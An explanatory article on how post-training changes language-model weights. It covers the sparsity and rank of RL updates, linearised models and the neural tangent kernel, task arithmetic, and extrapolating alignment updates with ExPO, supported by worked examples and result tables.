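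Two experiments confirm that rounding hides many changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32, a format with 24 significant binary digits. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes would be large enough to survive rounding, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

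The tolerance used by Mukherjee and colleagues can hide further changes. Bfloat16 values below about 0.002 are less than 0.00001 apart, so a small weight can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found lower sparsity, although they also studied different models.

We can still use the sparsity figures to limit how far the weights moved. A weight that rounds back to its starting value has moved by less than 0.4%. About two-thirds of the weights in each of the Qwen3 models in the table rounded back after RL, compared with fewer than one in five after SFT. The figures therefore support the claim that RL updates are small, but they don't show that RL changes only a few of the weights.

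Mukherjee and colleagues had separate evidence for a small set of important weights. They noted which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the run with all the others frozen. The two trained models matched on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. All the weights matched when the researchers relaxed the tolerance to 0.0001, but that is a demanding test only if training had moved the weights by more than 0.0001. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the partly frozen PRIME model scored 72.2% and the ordinary one scored 69.8%. The improvement therefore didn't depend on changing the frozen weights, whether or not rounding had erased tiny changes to them in the original run.

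### Where the changes go

RL updates are sparse but high-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank of the updates was more than 99% of the maximum in four models trained with DPO, GRPO, PRIME and KTO (another preference method). Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates for every algorithm they tested.

Rounding alone can raise the rank of an update. Suppose four weights in a 2 × 2 matrix all equal 1, and training adds 0.008 and 0.004 to the first row and 0.004 and 0.002 to the second. The rows of the update are multiples of each other, so it has rank 1. After rounding to bfloat16, the first three weights have risen by about 0.0078 and the fourth is unchanged. The rows are no longer multiples of each other, so the stored update has rank 2.

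Even when training produces a full-rank update, a low-rank update may work as well. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA, a method that restricts the update to a low rank, could match ordinary RL training even at rank 1.

A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. Zhu and colleagues compared how these values and directions changed in two Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematical performance, one trained with SFT and one with RL. The RL model kept almost the same singular values as the starting model, and its strongest directions barely rotated. SFT changed both much more. Models trained with DPO and with SimPO, a related preference method, resembled the RL models.

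The researchers argue that RL avoids directions where the objective curves sharply. If they are right, an RL update should stay close to linear for longer than its length alone suggests, which would help extrapolation. But they considered curvature too computationally demanding to measure in large reasoning models, so they used principal weights as a proxy. These are the weights that are largest when a matrix is approximated using only its strongest directions. RL changed fewer of them than chance would predict.

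Rounding could produce the same pattern. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. Zhu and colleagues also rotated the weights in some layers without changing what the model computes. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that two runs changed fell to chance level. This shows that the pattern depends on the starting weights. But the rotation also changes which weights are large, so the result doesn't show whether curvature or rounding causes the pattern.

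The stable singular values are harder to explain by rounding, but a short update can't rotate a matrix's strong directions very far, whichever way it points. SFT may just have made a longer update. Testing whether RL updates tend to follow low-curvature directions would require comparing updates of equal length or measuring the curvature itself.

### How much the outputs change

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how far SFT and RL moved a model's outputs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL models that performed similarly on the new task. The RL models kept more of their earlier abilities, and their outputs had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model's, although the RL objective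 had no KL penalty.

RL might change the model's outputs so little because it trains on the model's own answers, or because it pushes the model away from wrong ones. An experiment on the chemistry task tested both explanations. An RL method that learned only from correct answers still made small output changes. SimPO, which learns from wrong answers but in this experiment used answers from other sources, made large ones. So the important difference was whether the model trained on its own answers.

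This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding about training data and suggests why RL makes small changes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. Keeping only its correct answers, in their original proportions, gives a new distribution whose KL divergence from the old one is −log p. The divergence is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that no always-correct distribution is closer to the old one. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that RL without a penalty converges to the closest always-correct model that the network can represent.

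SFT has no preference for small changes, because it trains the model to copy whatever answers are in the data. If a question has several good answers, the data may use one that the model would rarely have produced. But SFT can make small changes if the answers in the data are close to what the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which a small network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any odd digit was an acceptable answer for an odd image. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

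### Old abilities or new ones

RL may only make a model's existing good answers more likely, without adding new ones. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but lost when each had many. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 60% would look like a new ability if each model had one attempt, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Wu and colleagues, in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), found that RLVR usually lost more of the base model's correct answers than it added.

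*Logit Grafting* also suggests that post-training mostly draws on abilities a model already has. It takes the change that post-training makes to a small model's scores for each possible next token and adds it to a larger model's scores as the larger model writes. The change was sparse and carried over to the larger model. Plausibly, the change affects how a model uses its knowledge, and the larger model supplies more knowledge of its own.

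By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that much longer training on a wide range of tasks let a model solve problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Finite testing can't prove that the base model would never succeed, since a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. But an ability may be new in practice if the base model's success rate was very low. If a solution needs 40 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it succeeds about once in 70 attempts. RL could teach this reliability on shorter problems, which the model sometimes solves, without ever sampling a full solution to the long one.

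I think the evidence supports the claim that RL depends, at least sometimes, on what the model can already do, but that improvements to existing skills can add up to abilities nobody could have found by sampling the base model. This is a weaker claim than "no new knowledge".

The weight counts are inconclusive because the share of weights changed varies widely between RL models. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, RL changed 62–64% of the weights in two *ProRL* models and 46–55% in three other models from the same starting point. But it changed only 14% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, in over 8,000 steps.

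Extrapolation doesn't strictly need the abilities to be old, because a newly learned skill can have a positive slope at the trained model too.

### Why length is a poor guide to behaviour

In the odd-and-even experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well different measurements predicted forgetting. The KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The total absolute change in the weights accounted for 34%. Weighting the changes by the Fisher matrix, which allows for how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, raised this only to 58%. Some models changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

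Deliberate edits to an update show the same thing more directly. The DARE method deletes a random share of the update's entries and enlarges the rest to compensate, so if it deletes 90%, it multiplies the remaining entries by 10. The edited update is then about 3.2 times as long as the original and points roughly 72 degrees away from it. Yet in the original DARE experiments, deleting 90% of the entries often had little effect on performance, and the same was sometimes true of deleting 99%.

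Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, tested how much the weight update from post-training can be edited in instruction-following, reasoning and vision models. They changed the update's individual values, the shape of their distribution, their relative sizes and even their signs. The models maintained their performance under substantial changes of every kind, up to a limit.

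One explanation of the limit uses a second-order approximation of the loss around the trained model, along with a quantity called editing intensity. In random deletion, each deleted or enlarged entry raises or lowers the loss slightly. The first-order effects cancel on average, but the second-order terms, which reflect curvature, do not. If we delete a share p of the entries, the average effect of these terms is proportional to p/(1 − p), which is 1 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Deletion can therefore seem harmless over a wide range of p and then quickly become damaging as p approaches 100%.

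The cancellation also depends on the edits being unrelated to the gradient. Suppose an update has a million entries, and changing any one of them by half raises or lowers the loss by 0.0005. If we choose the direction of each change at random, the total effect is typically about 0.5, but if we choose every direction so that the loss rises, an edit of the same length raises it by 500.

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, an earlier paper by the same team (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment of this kind on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers multiplied some entries of the update by a factor k and rescaled the others to compensate. When they chose the entries at random, the model solved about 76% of a set of school mathematics problems for every k from 0.5 to 1.5. They then chose entries by the sign of each entry's product with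 its gradient, and accuracy fell to 27% at k = 0.9 and to zero at k = 0.5.

Accuracy also collapsed when k was above 1, falling to 0.15% at k = 1.1. This is harder to explain because the first-order approximation predicts that these edits improve the model, since they strengthen the entries that should lower the loss and weaken the ones that should raise it. Accuracy and loss are different measures, but a collapse this severe suggests that the linear approximation can fail in some directions even when the edit is much shorter than the update.

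## When the network's output is linear in its weights

We can't judge from the length of an update whether a first-order approximation is accurate, so several groups have tested the approximation directly. They test function linearity by replacing a network with its linearised model and checking whether the outputs are the same. If they are, we can calculate how the network's outputs respond to an update, or to a multiple of it, without running the updated network.

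### The linearised model and its kernel

Let f(x; θ) be one output of a network for the input x, such as its score for one possible next token. The linearised model around the starting weights is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight at θ0, and it stays fixed during training. The linearised model is linear in the weights, but it can be a complicated function of the input because every input has its own gradient.

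Suppose a network outputs w1x + w2², with both weights starting at 1. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is initially (x, 2). We train it on one example, x = 1 with a target of 3. The network outputs 2, which is 1 too low. A gradient-descent step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights by 0.1 × 1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2).

That step also changes the outputs for other inputs. In the linearised model, the output for an input x′ changes by the learning rate (0.1) times the error (1) times

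K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. Here, K(1, x′) = x′ + 4.

| Input x′ | K(1, x′) | Output before | Linearised output after | Real output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.74 |
| −4 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −2.96 |

Training on x = 1 affects the output for x = 3 more than the output for x = 1. In the linearised model, it has no effect on the output for x = −4. The real outputs are all 0.04 higher than the linearised ones because the approximation leaves out the square of the change in w2.

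Since the gradients never change, the kernel doesn't either. With squared error, we can find the linearised model that training converges to by solving a set of linear equations, which is kernel regression. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel also stays constant when the original, non-linearised network trains, provided it is infinitely wide and starts from suitable random weights. Fine-tuned models have finite width and start from pre-trained weights, so the proof doesn't cover them.

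### When training is lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, worked out when a network's training stays close to that of its linearised model. A rough argument with a single weight leads to their criterion. If the output is a distance D from its target and has slope f′, the weight has to move by about D/f′. Over that distance, the slope changes by about f″ · D/f′. As a fraction of the original slope, the change is

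κ = D · |f″| / (f′)²

If κ is much less than 1, the slope barely changes before the output reaches its target, and training is lazy. For a network with many weights and outputs, Chizat and colleagues replace each quantity with its norm, a measure of its overall size. This version of the criterion is for squared error. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training.

Suppose the output is w² and w starts at 1, so f′ and f″ are both 2 there. With a target of 1.1, κ is 0.05, and the linearised model reaches the target at w = 1.05, where the real output is 1.1025. With a target of 3, κ is 1, and the linearised model reaches the target at w = 2, where the real output is 4.

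Lazy training depends on the scale of the output as well as the size of the network. If we multiply a model's output by 100, its first and second derivatives also grow a hundredfold, so f″/(f′)² shrinks a hundredfold. If D stays about the same, κ shrinks by the same factor. Almost any smooth model can therefore train lazily if its output is scaled up enough.

Chizat and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap between the real and linearised outputs. After roughly N steps of training, the gap is at most about N²κ times the initial distance to the target. With κ = 0.001, the bound is 10% of that distance after 10 steps, but after 100 steps it is ten times that distance, which is too loose to be informative. Under stronger assumptions, they proved a bound that does not depend on training time.

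A lazy network can't learn new features, because its only features are the gradients it starts with. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional image networks performed worse when pushed towards the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training probably doesn't explain most of deep learning's success.

The linear approximation is more likely to hold for fine-tuning because pre-training should make D smaller. A language model pre-trained on many film reviews can already roughly classify a new one as positive or negative, so it needs a much smaller correction than a network with random weights, and its gradients should change less during training. But κ also depends on the two derivatives, and pre-training isn't guaranteed to change those in a way that lowers κ. Alignment training with a reward also has no fixed target output from which to measure D.

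### Early tests on language models

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues ran one of the first thorough tests on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They said that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if a first-order approximation predicts the change in the output at each step and the gradients stay close to their values before training.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights that had learned to fill in missing words. The 14 tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news articles by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they drew five small training sets with 16 examples of each class, and five more with 64.

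Most of the experiments turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. For a film review, this meant adding "It was ___." and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Kernel regression reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those also showed kernel behaviour.

When the prompt was replaced with the usual alternative, a new classification layer on top of the model, kernel regression fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning. On the same tasks, the gap was only 3 points with a prompt. This fits the argument about D, because a good prompt makes the task resemble pre-training. Malladi and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks, in which fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the model's error on the prompted task vanishes as the width grows.

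Five tasks consistently failed to show it. On one of them, sorting questions by type, fine-tuning on 16 examples per class reached 80.3% accuracy, while kernel regression reached only 56.0%. The researchers attributed the failures to the prompts. The prompt for sorting questions was just a colon, and in two of the tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the answer "Maybe" made the combined text ungrammatical. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers suggested them after seeing the results, and they described these tasks' behaviour as a deeper mystery.

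Kernel regression can also succeed on a task where fine-tuning isn't lazy. It reliably solved the news-topic task, but fine-tuning with Adam (closely related to AdamW) didn't show kernel behaviour there. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task lazily, but their search had picked a larger one because it gave the best results. So whether an update is linear may depend on the training settings as much as on the task.

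The thresholds for kernel behaviour were lenient. A linearised model passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, a linearised model with 75% would pass. This standard may be enough for a theory of why fine-tuning works, but it's a weak basis for predicting the effect of a scaled update. The main experiments also used short classification tasks with at most 64 training examples per class, which is very different from training a model to write long answers.

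Malladi and colleagues used the kernel to explain why LoRA works. If ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with a high enough rank has almost the same kernel, so it should learn almost the same function.

### Making fine-tuning linear with a penalty

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a term to the training loss that penalises distance from the starting weights:

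(λ/2) · ‖θ − θ0‖²

Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, this one directly limits how far the weights move. Suppose the outputs start at a distance D from their targets and change by at most L per unit of movement in the weights. After training for a time t with squared error, the distance the weights have moved is at most

2LD · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

If L, D and λ are all 1, this limit is at most 2 however long training lasts. Without the penalty, it is 2t, which is 20 at t = 10.

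The researchers then bounded the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of a linearised model that trains separately on the same data. If M limits how fast the gradients change as the weights move, the gap is at most

2L²D · (4MD/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

With M = 0.1 and the other quantities still 1, the bound is about 1.0 at t = 1 and 3.2 at t = 2. But each model starts at a distance of 1 from the targets. If neither moves further away, the gap can't exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative by t = 2.

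The bound is also a limited measure of linearity: the "+1" in the formula keeps it positive even when M is 0 and the network is exactly linear. This happens because the linearised model in the proof is trained without the penalty, so it moves towards the targets while the penalty holds the network back. Part of the gap therefore comes from the penalty rather than from curvature.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the gap in RoBERTa-base fine-tuned with LoRA on two tasks: judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2).

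| λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

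A strong penalty brought the two models closer together, and accuracy held up well until λ = 50. But with weaker penalties, shorter updates were not always more linear. On SST-2, setting λ to 0.5 cut the distance by 72% but widened the output gap by 19%. Even the strongest penalty left a gap of 1.71, more than half the gap without a penalty.

In the row for ordinary fine-tuning (λ = 0), the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54, nearly as large as the 0.64 produced by changing a prediction from 50:50 to 99:1. The paper therefore supports the claim that a penalty can push fine-tuning towards the lazy regime. Despite its title, it doesn't show that fine-tuning is lazy without one, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not be. An engineer who extrapolates a released model usually can't assume that its developers used such a penalty.

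The kernel may still help forecast how hard a task will be. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it before training, from only 32 examples per dataset, and measured its condition number, which is roughly how much faster the linearised model learns the easiest pattern in the data than the hardest. When they trained the same set of weights on each of four datasets, accuracy after fine-tuning was higher where the condition number was lower. But when they trained different parts of the model on one dataset, the condition number changed by a factor of five or more while accuracy hardly changed. Four datasets are only weak evidence that the condition number predicts difficulty.

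### Applying an ordinary update to the linearised model

A task vector is the weight update from fine-tuning a model on one task. In task arithmetic, engineers add several task vectors to the same starting model to teach it several tasks at once, or subtract one to make it worse at that task. Subtracting a full task vector from the starting model corresponds to α = −2. Earlier researchers suspected that task arithmetic worked because fine-tuning was lazy. In a linearised model, adding two updates adds their effects on every output.

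In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this explanation on three sizes of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They fine-tuned each one separately on eight image-classification tasks, including car models, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. They then put the resulting task vectors into the linearised model without further training.

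If fine-tuning had been lazy, the linearised model would have performed about as well as the real one, but it was much less accurate on single tasks at every size. The researchers plotted those accuracies, and we can estimate the averages from their results for combined task vectors, which they report both as plain accuracy and as a share of single-task accuracy. Dividing the first by the second suggests that linearising the model lowered average single-task accuracy from about 93% to 70% for the smallest model, from 94% to 76% for the middle one, and from 96% to 84% for the largest.

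By these estimates, the linearised models recovered between 47% and 61% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Two of the three would pass the threshold that Malladi and colleagues used for linearity, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues treated the same kind of result as clear evidence against the lazy regime. So the two groups disagree more about how good an approximation has to be than about how networks behave.

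The linearised models were also less accurate when the researchers added all eight task vectors together:

| CLIP model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary task vectors, real network | Ordinary task vectors, linearised model | Linearised training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% | 88.5% |

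The real network scored 10 to 14 points higher than the linearised one with the same task vectors, so task arithmetic must rely partly on nonlinear effects.

For the last column, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the linearised model from the start, so that gradient descent optimised the update for fixed gradients. This closed most of the single-task gap, and adding the resulting task vectors gave better results than adding those from ordinary fine-tuning at every model size. Subtracting them also made the model forget more of the target task. The smallest model's accuracy on that task fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, while its accuracy on a separate control task was about the same in both cases.

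In a model like this, the outputs change in exact proportion to α, however large α is. Extrapolation can still be unsafe, because as α grows, the model's scores for the right answers may keep rising on some inputs and keep falling on others.

### Why task vectors can add up without linearity

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explained task arithmetic with a different property, weight disentanglement. A model has it if each task vector changes the outputs only for inputs from its own task. For two task vectors τ1 and τ2, this means that

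f(x; θ0 + τ1 + τ2) = f(x; θ0 + τ1) for inputs from task 1

f(x; θ0 + τ1 + τ2) = f(x; θ0 + τ2) for inputs from task 2

The same must hold when we scale the vectors, and inputs from neither task must keep their original outputs.

Two fine-tuning updates can combine perfectly even when the network is far from linear in its weights. Suppose a network outputs w1² for photographs of cars and w2³ for handwritten digits, with both weights starting at 1. Training on cars raises w1 to 2, and training on digits raises w2 to 2. With both updates added, the network outputs 4 for cars and 8 for digits, the same as when each task's update is applied alone. The model linearised at the starting weights outputs 3 for cars and 4 for digits.

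Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement either. If a network outputs w1 + w2 for every image, it is exactly linear in its weights, but any update that changes its output for cars also changes its output for digits.

An experiment with randomly initialised networks shows this second case. After ordinary training, the smallest network averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding its task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. With linearised training, the figures were 27.8% and 3.8%. Task arithmetic failed even though the linearised networks' outputs were exactly linear in their weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that disentanglement comes from pre-training.

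The kernel may explain how this works in linearised models. In the first example of this section, K(1, −4) was zero, so training on one input didn't change the output for the other. If the kernel is zero for every pair of inputs from two different tasks, training on one task can't affect the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a weaker version of this separation in CLIP. After linearised training on satellite photographs, the kernel patterns that represented the task were much stronger on those photographs than on pictures of cars.

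The researchers also measured disentanglement by scaling pairs of task vectors and checking whether adding one task's vector changed the predicted classes of the other task's images. Such changes were rare near the starting model but became more common beyond the trained models, where α is above 0. Extrapolating one update can therefore damage abilities that the original update did not affect. ExPO uses a single update, but that update may contain separate changes for tone, refusals and reasoning, which could interfere in the same way.

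Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, developed a penalty that reduces this interference during fine-tuning. They penalise changes to the model's final internal representations of inputs from other tasks. In the linearised model, the average squared change from a task vector τ is

(1 + α)² · τᵀGτ

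The matrix G is computed from the gradients at the starting model and averaged over the other tasks' inputs. Once someone has computed it, another engineer can train with the penalty without seeing those inputs, which helps if the data is private.

The full matrix is far too large to store. A single layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its part of G has around 350 billion entries. Porrello and colleagues approximate that part with two 768-by-768 matrices, which have about 1.2 million entries in total. They also merge the matrices from different tasks, so the memory and compute needed for the penalty don't grow with the number of tasks.

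They tested the penalty in both linearised and ordinary fine-tuning, and report that it makes performance less sensitive to the scale of the task vectors. The formula gives good reason to expect this in the linearised case, because doubling an update quadruples the average squared change on other tasks, but the result is still small if τᵀGτ is close to zero. In an ordinary network, G covers only the first-order effects. In the earlier example, the input x = −4 had no first-order change, but its actual output rose by 0.04, and would rise by 0.16 if we doubled the update. The penalty also doesn't measure whether a larger update helps the task it was trained for.

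### Testing the approximation as the update grows

Malladi and colleagues and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared real networks with linearised models at the full length of an update. To decide how far to extrapolate, an engineer needs to know how the error grows with α, and extrapolation starts from the trained model, so the approximation should too:

f(x; θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ f(x; θ1) + α · ∇f(x; θ1)·Δθ

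Common software can compute the last product without storing the gradient, using a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network once. Computing it once for each held-out input gives the linear prediction for every α. The engineer then runs the real network at several values of α and compares its outputs with the predictions.

In the network that outputs w1x + w2², training moved the weights to (1.1, 1.2). For x = 1, the slope along the update there is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.58, which gives these results:

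| α | Linear prediction | Real output | Error as a share of the real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.598 | 2.5984 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.84 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 3.12 | 3.16 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 4.86 | 5.50 | 21.6% |

If we start from the original weights instead, the prediction for α = 1 is 3.0, and the error is four times as large. A network can therefore fail the test around the starting model and still pass it for short steps beyond the trained one, so the poor results for linearised CLIP models don't rule out a good approximation over short extrapolations.

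The size of the error relative to the change in output depends on the input. For x = −4, the error at α = 1 is also 0.04, but the real output changes by only 0.12, so the error is a third of the change. If the engineer tests only inputs similar to the training data, the approximation may look much more accurate than it is on other inputs.

With a language model, it is best to compare the raw scores for each token, before the model turns them into probabilities. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the difference in their scores rises steadily from 0 to 2 to 4, the probability of the favoured token goes from 50% to 88% to 98%. The probabilities curve strongly even though the scores are linear. Both models should also score the same fixed answers, because if each writes its own, one different token can change everything that follows.

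Averages can hide errors here too, since an overestimate on one prompt can cancel an underestimate on another. It is better to average the absolute errors, separately for each kind of prompt. If the approximation holds up to α = 1 on mathematics but only up to α = 0.2 on harmful requests, mathematics scores can't justify extrapolating to α = 0.5.

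## What happens when alignment updates are scaled past the trained model

Researchers who extrapolate alignment updates usually skip such checks. They scale the update, run the new model on some prompts, and measure whether the answers have improved. Zheng and colleagues did this with ExPO for dozens of models and published the results between April 2024 and July 2025.

### Twelve released models

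Zheng and colleagues extrapolated twelve open models from 2023 and 2024, with between 1.8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers had trained five of the models with DPO, two with repeated rounds of DPO, and five with RLHF. For each model, Zheng and colleagues tried values of α between 0.1 and 0.5. The extrapolated models answered about 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 has judged competing answers. An outside reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored the answers, and they kept the α with the highest average score.

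They then tested the chosen models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of the model's answers with one from GPT-4. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The judge is biased towards long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for this. MT-Bench consists of open-ended questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

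| Model | Best α | Win rate gain (points) | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.3 | 3.8 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 0.02 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.1 | 0.9 | 13.2% → 14.0% | 0.04 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.2% → 11.7% | 0.03 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 0.5 | 4.3 | 15.5% → 17.6% | 0.26 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 0.5 | 7.6 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 0.24 |
| Snorkel 7B | 0.3 | 4.1 | 24.0% → 26.4% | 0.07 |
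| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 0.3 | 3.5 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 0.37 |
| Starling 7B alpha | 0.2 | 3.2 | 18.3% → 19.5% | 0.09 |
| Starling 7B beta | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0% → 4.3% | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.5 | 7.6 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.5 | 10.1 | 24.9% → 27.2% | 0.13 |

Every model improved on every measure, but many of the gains are small. The median gain is about 2 points for the length-controlled win rate and 0.08 for MT-Bench. On 805 instructions, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so several of the smaller gains could be noise. Noise is much less likely to explain the whole set, because if extrapolation had no effect, twelve independent models would all improve by chance about once in 4,096 tries. Several of the models come from the same family, so they aren't fully independent, but the consistency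 is still good evidence of a real effect.

The raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled win rate for all twelve models. The average gains were 4.4 and 2.1 points respectively, so AlpacaEval's length adjustment removes about half of the raw gain on average, and most of it for InternLM2 20B.

### Extrapolating partly trained models

The released models differ in too many ways to show what makes an update worth extrapolating, so Zheng and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They started with zephyr-7b-dpo, which Hugging Face had trained with one pass over about 61,000 preference pairs. Using the same recipe and SFT checkpoint, they trained new models for 10%, 20% and 40% as long, then extrapolated each of these models and the original.

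| Share of full training | Best α | Length-controlled win rate, trained | Length-controlled win rate, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The first version of the paper gives these as shares of the training data, while the version Zheng and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025 uses shares of the training steps. These are equivalent because in a single pass every step uses new data. The first version also includes a run on 5% of the data, for which the best α was 25.

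In the best-known result, a model given 20% of the training and then extrapolated scored 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for the fully trained model. This took about 3 GPU-hours, including half an hour to search for α, instead of 12. But extrapolation also raised the fully trained model's score to 20.2%. The gap of about 1 point is too small to show that the shorter run gives a better model, though the result suggests that most of the training was unnecessary for this benchmark when extrapolation is used.

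The researchers used an extra 1,000 prompts to choose α, which gave ExPO an advantage over the ordinary models. To check whether this mattered, they trained the ordinary models further on the same prompts, with preference labels. For the 20% model, the extra training raised the average reward by 0.09, while extrapolation raised it by 1.71. For the fully trained model, the extra training lowered the average reward by 0.02, while extrapolation raised it by 0.15.

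### How straight the reward curve is

The reward scores provide a rough check of objective linearity. Training for 20% of the steps raised the average reward on AlpacaEval's instructions from 3.42 to 4.70, a gain of 1.28 from one full update. If the reward kept rising at that rate, an α of 2.5 would add 3.20, but it added only 2.25.

| Share of full training | Best α | Reward gain from training | Straight-line prediction for ExPO | Actual gain from ExPO |
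|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 0.55 | 4.40 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.28 | 3.20 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 2.35 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 2.74 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The gains were 17% to 56% smaller than a linear extrapolation predicts. The shortfall was larger, 51% to 81%, on the prompts that Zheng and colleagues used to choose α. The objective therefore curves noticeably even at values of α that work well.

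Beyond the best α, the reward drops sharply and the answers become abnormally long. Some models write gibberish or never finish. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a total update that is too large for the first-order approximation, which would also explain why longer training runs need a smaller α. An α of 8 is less drastic than it sounds because it multiplies a very short update.

### Amplified length bias

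Extrapolation at the best α also made answers longer. The 20% model's average answer grew from 294 tokens to 567. In the UltraFeedback training data, preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. This mild preference for length in the data led to answers nearly 80% longer than the preferred ones.

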